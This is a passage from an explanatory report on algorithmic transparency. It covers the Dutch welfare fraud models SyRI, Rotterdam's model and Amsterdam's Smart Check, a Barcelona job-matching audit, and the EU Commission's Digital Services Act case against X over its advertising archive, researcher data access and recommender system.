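One criticism is that the result depends on Spanish access law, which covers information held by public bodies and so would not have helped CK against a private credit agency. The right of access could also be weakened, since the Tribunal Supremo calls it constitutional but not fundamental, and Parliament sets its limits. El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* describes a bill to reinforce the secrecy of the tax authority's algorithms, which lapsed only because of a general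 election.

Even in Spain, a public body that buys its software from a company could make a stronger case for secrecy, because much of the court's answer on intellectual property rests on the fact that the state wrote and owns BOSCO.

Parts of the ruling's reasoning could arguably apply outside Spain. The Tribunal Supremo also relied on a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Hungary, which recognises a right to official information if the requester acts as a public watchdog and seeks the information for that purpose, and if the information is of public interest and already available. Civio met all of these conditions, and a similar group in another European country could argue that it does too. The Tribunal Supremo also cited a 2024 EU regulation whose preamble favours open-source software in public administration because it permits independent audits. Neither source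 obliges a foreign court to order the release of code, but requesters could cite both.

The other criticism is that BOSCO is too simple to be a useful precedent for AI. This is largely right about what a reader can learn from code, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the case, because a short list of conditions can decide who gets a benefit as firmly as a complicated model can. The AI Act gives regulators confidential access to the code of some high-risk systems, but it may not cover simple programs such as BOSCO or a credit score with hand-set weights. A request like Civio's may then be the main way for an outsider to check such a program.

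In Galicia the problem could be the reverse. If the job-matching model was trained on data, Civio might win in court and receive a file of weights, but no regulation specifies what those weights should be.

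## Dutch welfare fraud models: what outsiders learned from the files

Dutch law sets out who is entitled to welfare, but not which recipients a fraud investigator should visit first. When an authority uses software to make that choice, outsiders cannot check the software against a regulation as Civio could with BOSCO. They have to examine how it treats people, using whatever the authority releases. The Dutch state kept the workings of a system called SyRI secret even from a court. Rotterdam gave journalists a model it had already stopped using, and Amsterdam let outsiders examine one while still developing it.

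All this happened against the background of a national scandal over child care benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An algorithm had helped select parents for investigation, but it is still unclear how much of the damage it caused.

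### SyRI: a model the judges could not see

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, combined public bodies' existing records to pick out people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. Municipalities, the tax administration and other bodies could jointly ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run it. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and benefits.

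A government processor replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the combined files with a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged. Analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which of these people should be the subject of a risk report, which the authorities could keep for two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned, though they could ask to consult a register of reports.

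Several civil society groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state. In court, the state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing files. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check this description, because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators and had offered nothing else that the judges could verify. The state said it withheld the model and indicators because citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew them.

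The state explained the model only in general terms. Each indicator carried points, unlikely indicators carried more, and a file whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. The published examples included a couple who claim benefits from separate addresses while living together, and a bank balance that grows exponentially within a year. The state did not explain what evidence supported its examples or how the inspectorate had validated the model.

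On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fraud causes serious economic damage and that a government may use new technology, including risk profiles, against it. But an intrusion into private life must be proportionate to its purpose, and the judges could not conclude that this intrusion was proportionate because they had no insight into the model.

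The secrecy counted against the state. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against a method they did not know, and people the model had not flagged could not find out whether the authorities had used their data properly. The court also worried about discrimination. The authorities had run SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the model might have tied poverty or a migrant background to fraud. The state pointed out that analysts checked the flagged files for mistakes, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

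The judgment does not require every fraud model to be public. The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which leaves room for qualified transparency. It also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined, so publishing the model might not have saved the law.

Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the ruling against SyRI, noting that the secrecy had made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge the government's decisions. But the court refused the claimants' request for the risk models used in two projects, and they won the case without learning whether SyRI discriminated. The court reasoned that a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests and that the state did not have to disclose a model merely because the law behind it was unlawful.

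### Rotterdam: how journalists got the model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others were visited at home by investigators who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even a small error could lead the city to cut a person's benefits or demand money back.

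The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which later published its findings with WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that, of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also provided the list of variables, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model later, when it faced the prospect of a lawsuit.

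The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent histograms of each variable instead. But the file that generated the histograms contained the real data, row by row, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake. According to Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, the public got a full picture of the model six years after it was first used.

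### Changing one trait at a time

Rotterdam's model consists of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person that ends in a number. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city trained it on data about people it had already investigated, labelled by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. The 315 inputs include age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' remarks about appearance.

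An invented model with two trees shows why such a file is hard to read:

```
Tree A   under 30?                     yes: +0.4   no: -0.2
Tree B   passed the Dutch requirement? yes: -0.3
         if not, moved in past 2 years? yes: +0.5   no: +0.1
```

A 26-year-old who moved last year and has not passed the language requirement gets a total of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total), turns this into a score of 0.71. If she had passed, her total would be 0.1 and her score 0.52. A man of 50 who has lived at the same address for ten years and has not passed gets a total of −0.1 and a score of 0.48, which would fall to 0.38 if he had passed. Not having passed therefore adds 0.19 to her score and 0.10 to his. The language requirement has no single weight that a reader could look up in the model, so the only way to find its effect across a population is to score many people twice,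 once as having passed and once as not having passed.

Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. The first compared groups in the unaltered training data, for example the shares of men and of women who scored in the riskiest tenth. For the second, the journalists made two copies of the entire dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left all other entries unchanged, and scored both. The second test applies the matched-CV method on a larger scale, using real people's records instead of invented applications.

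The two tests can give quite different results because traits tend to occur together. Parents appeared in the top tenth almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Most of the excess must have come from other things parents have in common, such as past relationships. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when the journalists changed only sex, so something else about the women was partly offsetting the penalty. Lighthouse Reports suggests that they may have spoken better Dutch. With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man.

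Language mattered more, as the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists recorded everyone as speaking poor Dutch as when they recorded everyone as speaking good Dutch. Age had the strongest effect of any single variable. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the journalists combined traits into profiles, the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

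None of this proves that the scores were wrong. Young people might break the rules more often, or earlier investigators might have scrutinized them more closely. To distinguish between these explanations, the journalists needed to know whom the city had caught, but the city withheld that information on privacy grounds. So they could not calculate error rates for each group, which ProPublica had done for COMPAS.

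However, the city had little data to justify how its model scored young people. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880. The journalists' tests also had a weakness, since changing one trait at a time can create unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

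### What the documents alone would have shown

The files included the city's own evaluation, which found that the model was only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, whom Lighthouse Reports consulted, called this "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure warrants, but the improvement is a weak justification for ranking people by their mental health and romantic relationships. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

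Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes an earlier stage, when the journalists had code and documentation but no training data. They could carry out only a partial audit, which let them assess the quality of the data and the model's accuracy. The city's list of variables ranked age as the most important, but such a ranking does not show whether young or old people score higher. A reader of the list also would not have guessed that an empty comment field could count against someone. Caseworkers wrote fewer remarks about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and the missing remark slightly raised the score for the profile of a migrant worker.

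The training code could not have filled these gaps, because it specifies how the model learns but doesn't contain what it learned. With the model file alone, the journalists could have scored invented people and varied their traits. Comparing real groups required data on real people, which the journalists had only because of the city's mistake.

Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that its own tests had shown similar bias, that it had changed the selection of variables four times, and that it had suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But it declined to share details of the replacement it was working on, so outsiders could examine only the suspended model.

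### Amsterdam: a fair model that failed its trial

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to screen new welfare applications and decide which ones an investigator should examine, as caseworkers had done until then. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in 2023, the city disclosed them immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. Lighthouse examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

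Smart Check used 15 data points, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age. The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so that a reader can see what raised a score. These contributions are hard to separate in Rotterdam's model, which uses 500 decision trees.

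The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients. The council did not approve the project, though the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte did. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council argued that it was disproportionate to put everyone through the algorithm when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

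Whether the model was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

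The first three measures showed a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last showed a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS over the same conflict between measures.

Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is defensible, but the table shows that it would leave non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. About 53 percent of the Dutch applicants merited no investigation, compared with about 40 percent of the others. If 13.7 percent of each group were wrongly flagged, the risk for those who had done nothing wrong would be 34 percent among non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent among Dutch applicants.

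Before launching the model, the city ran it on about a year of past applications and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few authorities do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

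The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who had not merited it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the rate of wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

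In the summer of 2023, Smart Check screened all applications in a three-month pilot. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of its original bias. The number of investigations rose, but their chance of finding a problem barely changed. In late November the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

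The model failed partly because its training cases came from an unusually suspicious population. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary practice. The cut-off score of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and the city had no human decisions from the same months for comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers entirely. In an interview in Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that nobody can really establish discrimination until it has occurred, and says she would rather tackle its causes than correct a model afterwards.

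The design and early tests alone gave reason to expect the pilot to succeed. In its Smart Check entry on the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the system as out of use but still claims that it selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

The journalists could check the pilot's results without seeing any applicant's record. They wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for eight demographic groupings, before and after the reweighting. The totals included how many applicants were wrongly flagged, so the journalists could calculate the error rates they had lacked in Rotterdam. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of manipulation, and the totals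 largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports.

### Would people game the system?

Authorities usually give two arguments for keeping fraud models secret. The first, which the state made in the SyRI case, is that people who know the indicators will adjust their conduct. The second is that the technology is proprietary.

As with the warehouse company's CV scores, the danger of disclosure depends on the input. Rotterdam's model counted how often recipients had emailed the city, and a recipient who knew whether emails raised or lowered the score could easily have sent more or fewer. Knowing that youth raises the score helps nobody, because people can't change their age. The danger also depends on how much detail is disclosed. A couple who falsely claim to live apart would learn little from being told that the state looks for such couples, but they could use the exact number of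 points that triggers a report.

The Dutch cases offer little evidence on whether disclosing a model helps applicants game it. Rotterdam's model was out of service when journalists published it. Amsterdam disclosed its model to reporters before the pilot, but they published two years after the pilot. Investigations rose during the pilot, whereas they should have fallen if applicants had somehow learned to avoid flags. However, the pilot lasted only three months, and accounts of it do not mention any check for gaming.

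Even a reasonable fear that people will game the model does not justify withholding verifiable information from judges as well as the public, as the Dutch state did. Qualified transparency would have given the judges that information while keeping the indicators from the public. An authority can also investigate some people at random, as Rotterdam did alongside its model, so that nobody can be sure of escaping a check by keeping their score low.

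### Would personal data leak?

Rotterdam accidentally released personal data in a file it had prepared specifically to avoid doing so. The rows contained no names, but they gave hundreds of details about people, including addiction and mental health, and an acquaintance might well have recognised someone. Lighthouse Reports restricted access to the file and planned to delete it after publication. There are no reports that the leak harmed anyone.

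This is a good reason to keep individual records inside the authority, but a weaker reason to withhold a model's design, variables or error rates. Amsterdam's arrangement shows that outsiders can test a model on real people's records without the records leaving the authority. Such testing takes time and requires the authority's cooperation, and a hostile authority could return false numbers. A court-appointed expert or a regulator on the premises could reduce that risk.

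### When the supplier has the answers

Rotterdam and Amsterdam could open their models to outsiders because they had the files. Many other agencies lack such files or believe they may not share them. Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, obtained public agencies' contracts for Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. The contracts required the supplier to deliver validation tests, but when the centre asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary.

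*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) examines how a supplier's secrecy affects the agency itself. The paper is an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers' vacancies. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists. The supplier did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, how it weights each signal, or whether anyone had tested it for fairness.

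The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall, women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.4 percent of women and 9.5 percent of men. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether this gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates, which leaves the agency without knowing what to fix.

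The supplier is only partly to blame. The agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used or their reasons for rejecting people, and it did not systematically collect employers' final decisions. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. An auditor could not have reconstructed those choices even with the platform's full code.

Galdón-Clavell proposes that public agencies buy high-risk systems only if the contract guarantees access to enough documentation, operational data and test results for an independent audit. Her organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits and would benefit, but the timing she suggests is sensible because a buyer has the most influence before it signs and much less once its staff depend on the product. A small municipality may still find that no supplier accepts its terms. Several would then have to buy together,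 or national law would have to set the terms for all of them.

The Fraudcaster contracts suggest that a contract should also specify what the agency may release and to whom. A clause that entitles only the agency to the test results is of little use to a journalist if the agency then treats them as the supplier's secret.

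## X: researcher access, advertising archives and the recommender inquiry

Outsiders can rely on duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) to scrutinise the largest online platforms, whereas a city has to negotiate with a software supplier to see its test results. The strictest duties apply to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, in April 2023, and the duties took effect on 28 August that year.

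Article 39 requires a platform to keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. Each entry must show the advertisement and state who placed it, who paid for it, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. The platform must keep the entry for a year after it last showed the advertisement. Anyone should be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, either on a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A journalist could then search for miracle cures advertised to pensioners without knowing the seller.

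Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and share counts. A study of election disinformation may need a million posts, too many to collect one at a time. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Unlike applicants for unpublished data, they do not need a national authority's approval.

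Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. A platform must state the main parameters in its terms and conditions, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options for changing them. The platform writes this description itself, and readers cannot check it against the system.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's decision against X (2025) divides the sum into €45 million for misleading "verified" checkmarks, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for researcher access. A separate inquiry covered the recommender system.

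### An archive with a built-in delay

To search X's archive, a user had to choose one advertiser, one member state and a period, so they had to know the advertiser in advance. The results came as a spreadsheet with a link to each advertisement instead of its content, and the link could fail if the advertiser deleted the post.

Every search also took at least three minutes and twenty seconds, even when it found nothing. The European Commission found that the user's browser sent X a request every two seconds to check whether the report was ready, and that the report arrived only after exactly 100 requests. When the Commission's staff sent the requests faster, they got accurate reports in 15 seconds. X confirmed that the waiting time did not depend on the number of advertisements. It denied slowing the tool on purpose and blamed technical constraints, but the staff's experiment makes that explanation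 hard to believe.

At 200 seconds a search, looking up one advertiser in all 27 member states would take 90 minutes, and looking up 200 advertisers would take 300 hours.

Many advertisements were missing from X's archive. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a Paris institute for complex systems, had a collection of 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France. He searched the archive for a random sample of 250 and found 58 percent of them. The 151 users may not be typical of X's French audience, but this hardly matters because the archive should have contained nearly every advertisement they saw. Most of the missing advertisements came from suspended or deleted accounts, and researchers may have particular reason to examine these.

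The Commission also found that entries had disappeared. In May 2024, its search for one large advertiser in Germany returned more than 260 advertisements. The same search in June returned an empty file, although some of the advertisements were less than a year old.

X supplied a separate file of commercial communications, which are posts that users declare to be promotional. It had at least 161 million rows, but each entry appeared at least 57 times, so at most about 2.8 million were distinct. The file was too large for ordinary software to open. The API did not work for the Commission's staff even when they paid for a subscription, and it still failed in February 2025, seven months after X said it had fixed the fault.

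Outsiders could find most of these failings because anyone could use the archive. The research company CheckFirst had told X about the broken API in November 2023, and had published a comparison of platforms' archives with the Mozilla Foundation in April 2024. The Commission's trials were also mostly black-box tests. X's external auditors had nevertheless concluded that the archive complied with the law.

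### Public posts that researchers could not collect

Until the spring of 2023, Twitter ran a program that let thousands of academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. When Article 40(12) took effect that August, researchers could buy the same access as any company, at $5,000 a month for up to a million posts. According to the European Commission, researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects between April and November. X argued that researchers could have applied through a general email address, but none of those the Commission interviewed had known about it.

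X introduced an application form in November 2023, after the Commission had asked what it was doing for researchers. By 8 May 2024 it had given access to 12 researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) cites an acceptance rate of 4.7 percent, which was mistakenly left unredacted in the first public copy of the decision. The two figures imply about 255 applications, a total that is redacted in that copy.

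Article 40(12) requires researchers to use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, and X rejected many applicants based on its reading of that word. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who studies disinformation in several countries' elections, including some in the EU. On X's reading, the project was too broad and the researcher was ineligible because they lived outside the EU. The Commission decided that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, and that a comparison with other countries can contribute to understanding risks in the EU. It also held that X could not exclude people for living outside the EU or for having no institutional affiliation.

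The narrow reading also affected approved projects. One successful applicant told the Commission they had written a deliberately cautious proposal about election misinformation that would be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would not cover misinformation more broadly.

X's terms also banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. The Commission held that a platform may not apply such a ban to researchers who qualify under Article 40(12). As Marsh and Seiling read the decision, these researchers do not need X's permission in advance, but X may block a scraper until the person running it shows that they qualify.

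The Commission needed evidence from X to build this part of the case. More than 20 researchers and experts gave it information, and rejected applicants could describe their own refusals. But only X could supply its internal checklist, in which the word "solely" was underlined, or reveal that three employees reviewed applications alongside other work. The Commission obtained both through formal requests for information. Before X replied to its objections, the Commission had also criticised X for limiting access to six months, but Marsh and Seiling note that it did not find a breach on that point.

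### The appeal and the action plan

X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports three cases: one by Elon Musk, one by X.AI Holdings, and a joint one by the company that runs X in Europe and its parent, X Holdings. The United States has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

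*Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official EUR-Lex notice of one case, sets out eight grounds. X.AI Holdings disputes that the Commission can treat Musk and his companies as a single provider and make them jointly liable. It objects to being fined for a period before it existed and says the Commission denied it full access to the evidence. It also argues that the Commission invented archive and researcher access duties that Articles 39 and 40(12) do not contain.

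That last argument has some force for the archive's search fields. The law requires "multicriteria queries", and a search by advertiser, country and date uses several criteria. The Commission answers that researchers cannot use the tool to find unknown advertisers if they must name the advertiser first, which seems the better reading of the law's purpose. But even if the judges side with X on this, they would still have to deal with the missing advertisements and an API that did not work, because neither failing depends on how many search fields the law requires.

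The appeal did not suspend the deadlines for the remedies. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to fix them. It also had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the advertising archive and researcher access, or face daily penalties.

The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised better search features, faster responses and a working API for its advertising archive. Researchers are to get free access and quicker decisions, and X's terms will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities that supervise the DSA, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly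 because of its provisions for an audit.

X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. By then, more than three years will have passed since Article 40(12) began to apply to it. Researchers cannot fully reconstruct what they missed, because disinformation and the accounts that spread it often disappear within weeks.

Some researchers have gone to court instead of waiting for a Commission investigation. A lawsuit can be faster, though an election leaves little time for either. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections, sought data from X on the German federal election of February 2025. The Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide it, but X resisted and the election passed. The court later dismissed the application for lack of urgency, but accepted that researchers can sue in Germany. In February 2026, Berlin's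 higher court ordered X to give the organisation access to data on Hungary's election that April.

### What a research tool can leave out

Researchers may get poor data even when a platform grants them access immediately. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test on Instagram and TikTok. They ran program-controlled accounts (sock puppets) during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the accounts received, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

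On Instagram, 49 percent of the posts were unavailable because their authors had too few followers. Stories, which vanish after 24 hours, never reached researchers because new content could take up to four days to appear in the tools. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 percent of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some of the posts that became inaccessible had already been viewed millions of times.

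The tools also left out details about the posts they did return. TikTok sent 186 items of information about a post to an ordinary user's browser but only 32 to researchers. The items missing across the two platforms included signs that a platform had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people. Researchers can therefore observe users' actions more easily than the platforms' own.

Bekavac and Palmieri argue that X's promises don't rule out any of this. X has committed to provide "appropriate volumes" of data, but nobody has defined the phrase. They want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users actually see, which is a better test than checking whether X has an application form. That comparison requires independently collected data, so the scraping ban matters even to researchers who have official access. X could still block scrapers by technical means after removing the ban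 from its terms.

Platforms say that a broad definition of public data would endanger privacy. Little-known people may not expect anyone to study their posts, so those posts deserve some care. But Bekavac and Palmieri find X's version of the argument unconvincing, because X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. TikTok later settled a similar dispute over its advertising archive, but the researcher-access case remained open. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* lists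 TikTok's binding commitments, which include showing each advertisement in full, as users saw it.

### The recommender code that X published

Twitter published much of its recommender code in March 2023, and X published code for a new version, based on its chatbot Grok, in January 2026. Both releases went well beyond the plain-language statement that Article 27 requires.

The 2023 code showed the main steps. The system gathered candidate posts, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers. A neural network then estimated how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it or react in other ways. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

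score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ might be the probability of a like and *w*₁ the weight of a like. Twitter also published the weights it was using at the time, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. It withheld the trained network, the training data and the code for advertising. The 2026 release contains the same kind of sum but not the values of the weights.

Two invented posts show how much depends on those values. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a picture of a garden and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4 percent chance of liking a political insult and a 3 percent chance of replying to it.

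| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Garden | Insult | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 | Insult |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.050 | Garden |

The order changes when the weight of a reply passes 1.5. X could change the order by adjusting that one setting, without changing the published formula.

Outsiders also cannot calculate the probabilities without the trained network. Researchers can use the code to learn which reactions the system rewards, or train a substitute network on their own data to see what it favours. They cannot reproduce a real user's feed or confirm that X runs the code it published. Readers of the 2023 release found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter replied that it used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. The labels were a good reason to ask questions, but readers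 could not prove from the code alone how the live system used them.

Sock puppets can help here because they record the feed that the live system produces. Researchers could use them to find that new accounts see a particular politician's posts unusually often, but not to determine whether the cause was a weight, the trained network or the behaviour of other users.

### What the Commission can demand

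The Commission can obtain what X left out. Article 40(1) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give the Commission the data it needs to check compliance, and Article 40(3) requires them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, including recommender systems. During inspections under Article 69, officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and require explanations of its algorithms. Under Article 72, the Commission can monitor a platform by ordering access to its databases and algorithms, and it can appoint outside experts to help.

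To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can interpret the results. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it opened in Seville in 2023, employs data scientists and other specialists for this purpose. The centre contributed to the archive case, for example by recording the error message from X's API.

In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs so that its staff could measure directly how widely posts and accounts spread. They could then compare the results with any intentions the engineers had recorded in the documents. The preservation order matters because X can change the system's ranking weights within hours.

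A year later the Commission widened the inquiry to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender. It also opened a new investigation into Grok after users used the chatbot to undress real people, including children, in photographs. In December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated that investigation as a test of whether the law can be enforced. The Commission has gone further with TikTok, telling it in November to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

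The public learns much less than the Commission does. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains that the Commission presumes it should not disclose the evidence it collects under the DSA. Some secrecy is reasonable during an investigation, and publishing a recommender's exact weights could help spammers. But outsiders had to wait even for the reasons behind the fine. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026, trying to portray it as censorship, and the Commission released its own version only in May, as MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports.

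The Commission applied the same presumption to a risk report that X had written about itself. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed and recommended that the Commission at least consider releasing the report. The Commission did not follow her recommendation.

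## Vetted researchers: applying for platforms' unpublished data

The DSA lets academics, as well as the Commission, obtain platforms' internal data. Under Article 40(4) to (11), academics can apply to a national authority, which can order a very large platform to give them unpublished data for a study of systemic risks in the EU or of the platform's measures against those risks. The authority decides who gets access, whereas X itself decided which researchers could collect public posts. The AI Act contains no similar right.

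Researchers had to wait more than two years after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms before they could use this right. The DSA left the procedure to a delegated act, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. The European Commission (2025) adopted the act in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October.

The preamble to the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, archives of moderated content and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a platform gives two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the outcomes.

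Suppose a platform lowers the weight of replies in its recommender for 100,000 users and leaves it unchanged for another 100,000. Users in the first group then see an average of nine political insults a week, and users in the second see twelve. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, the new weight almost certainly caused the difference. Researchers using sock puppet accounts cannot run such a test, but the platform may already have the results of one.

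### From application to data

A researcher applies through an online portal and needs a separate application for each platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, lists seven criteria. Each researcher must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose the project's funding;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data;
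5. show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate;
6. carry out the research to help understand systemic risks in the EU and assess measures against them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the DSA there. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides on the application. A researcher in the EU can apply to that coordinator directly or to the one in her institution's country, which gives an initial opinion and forwards the application.

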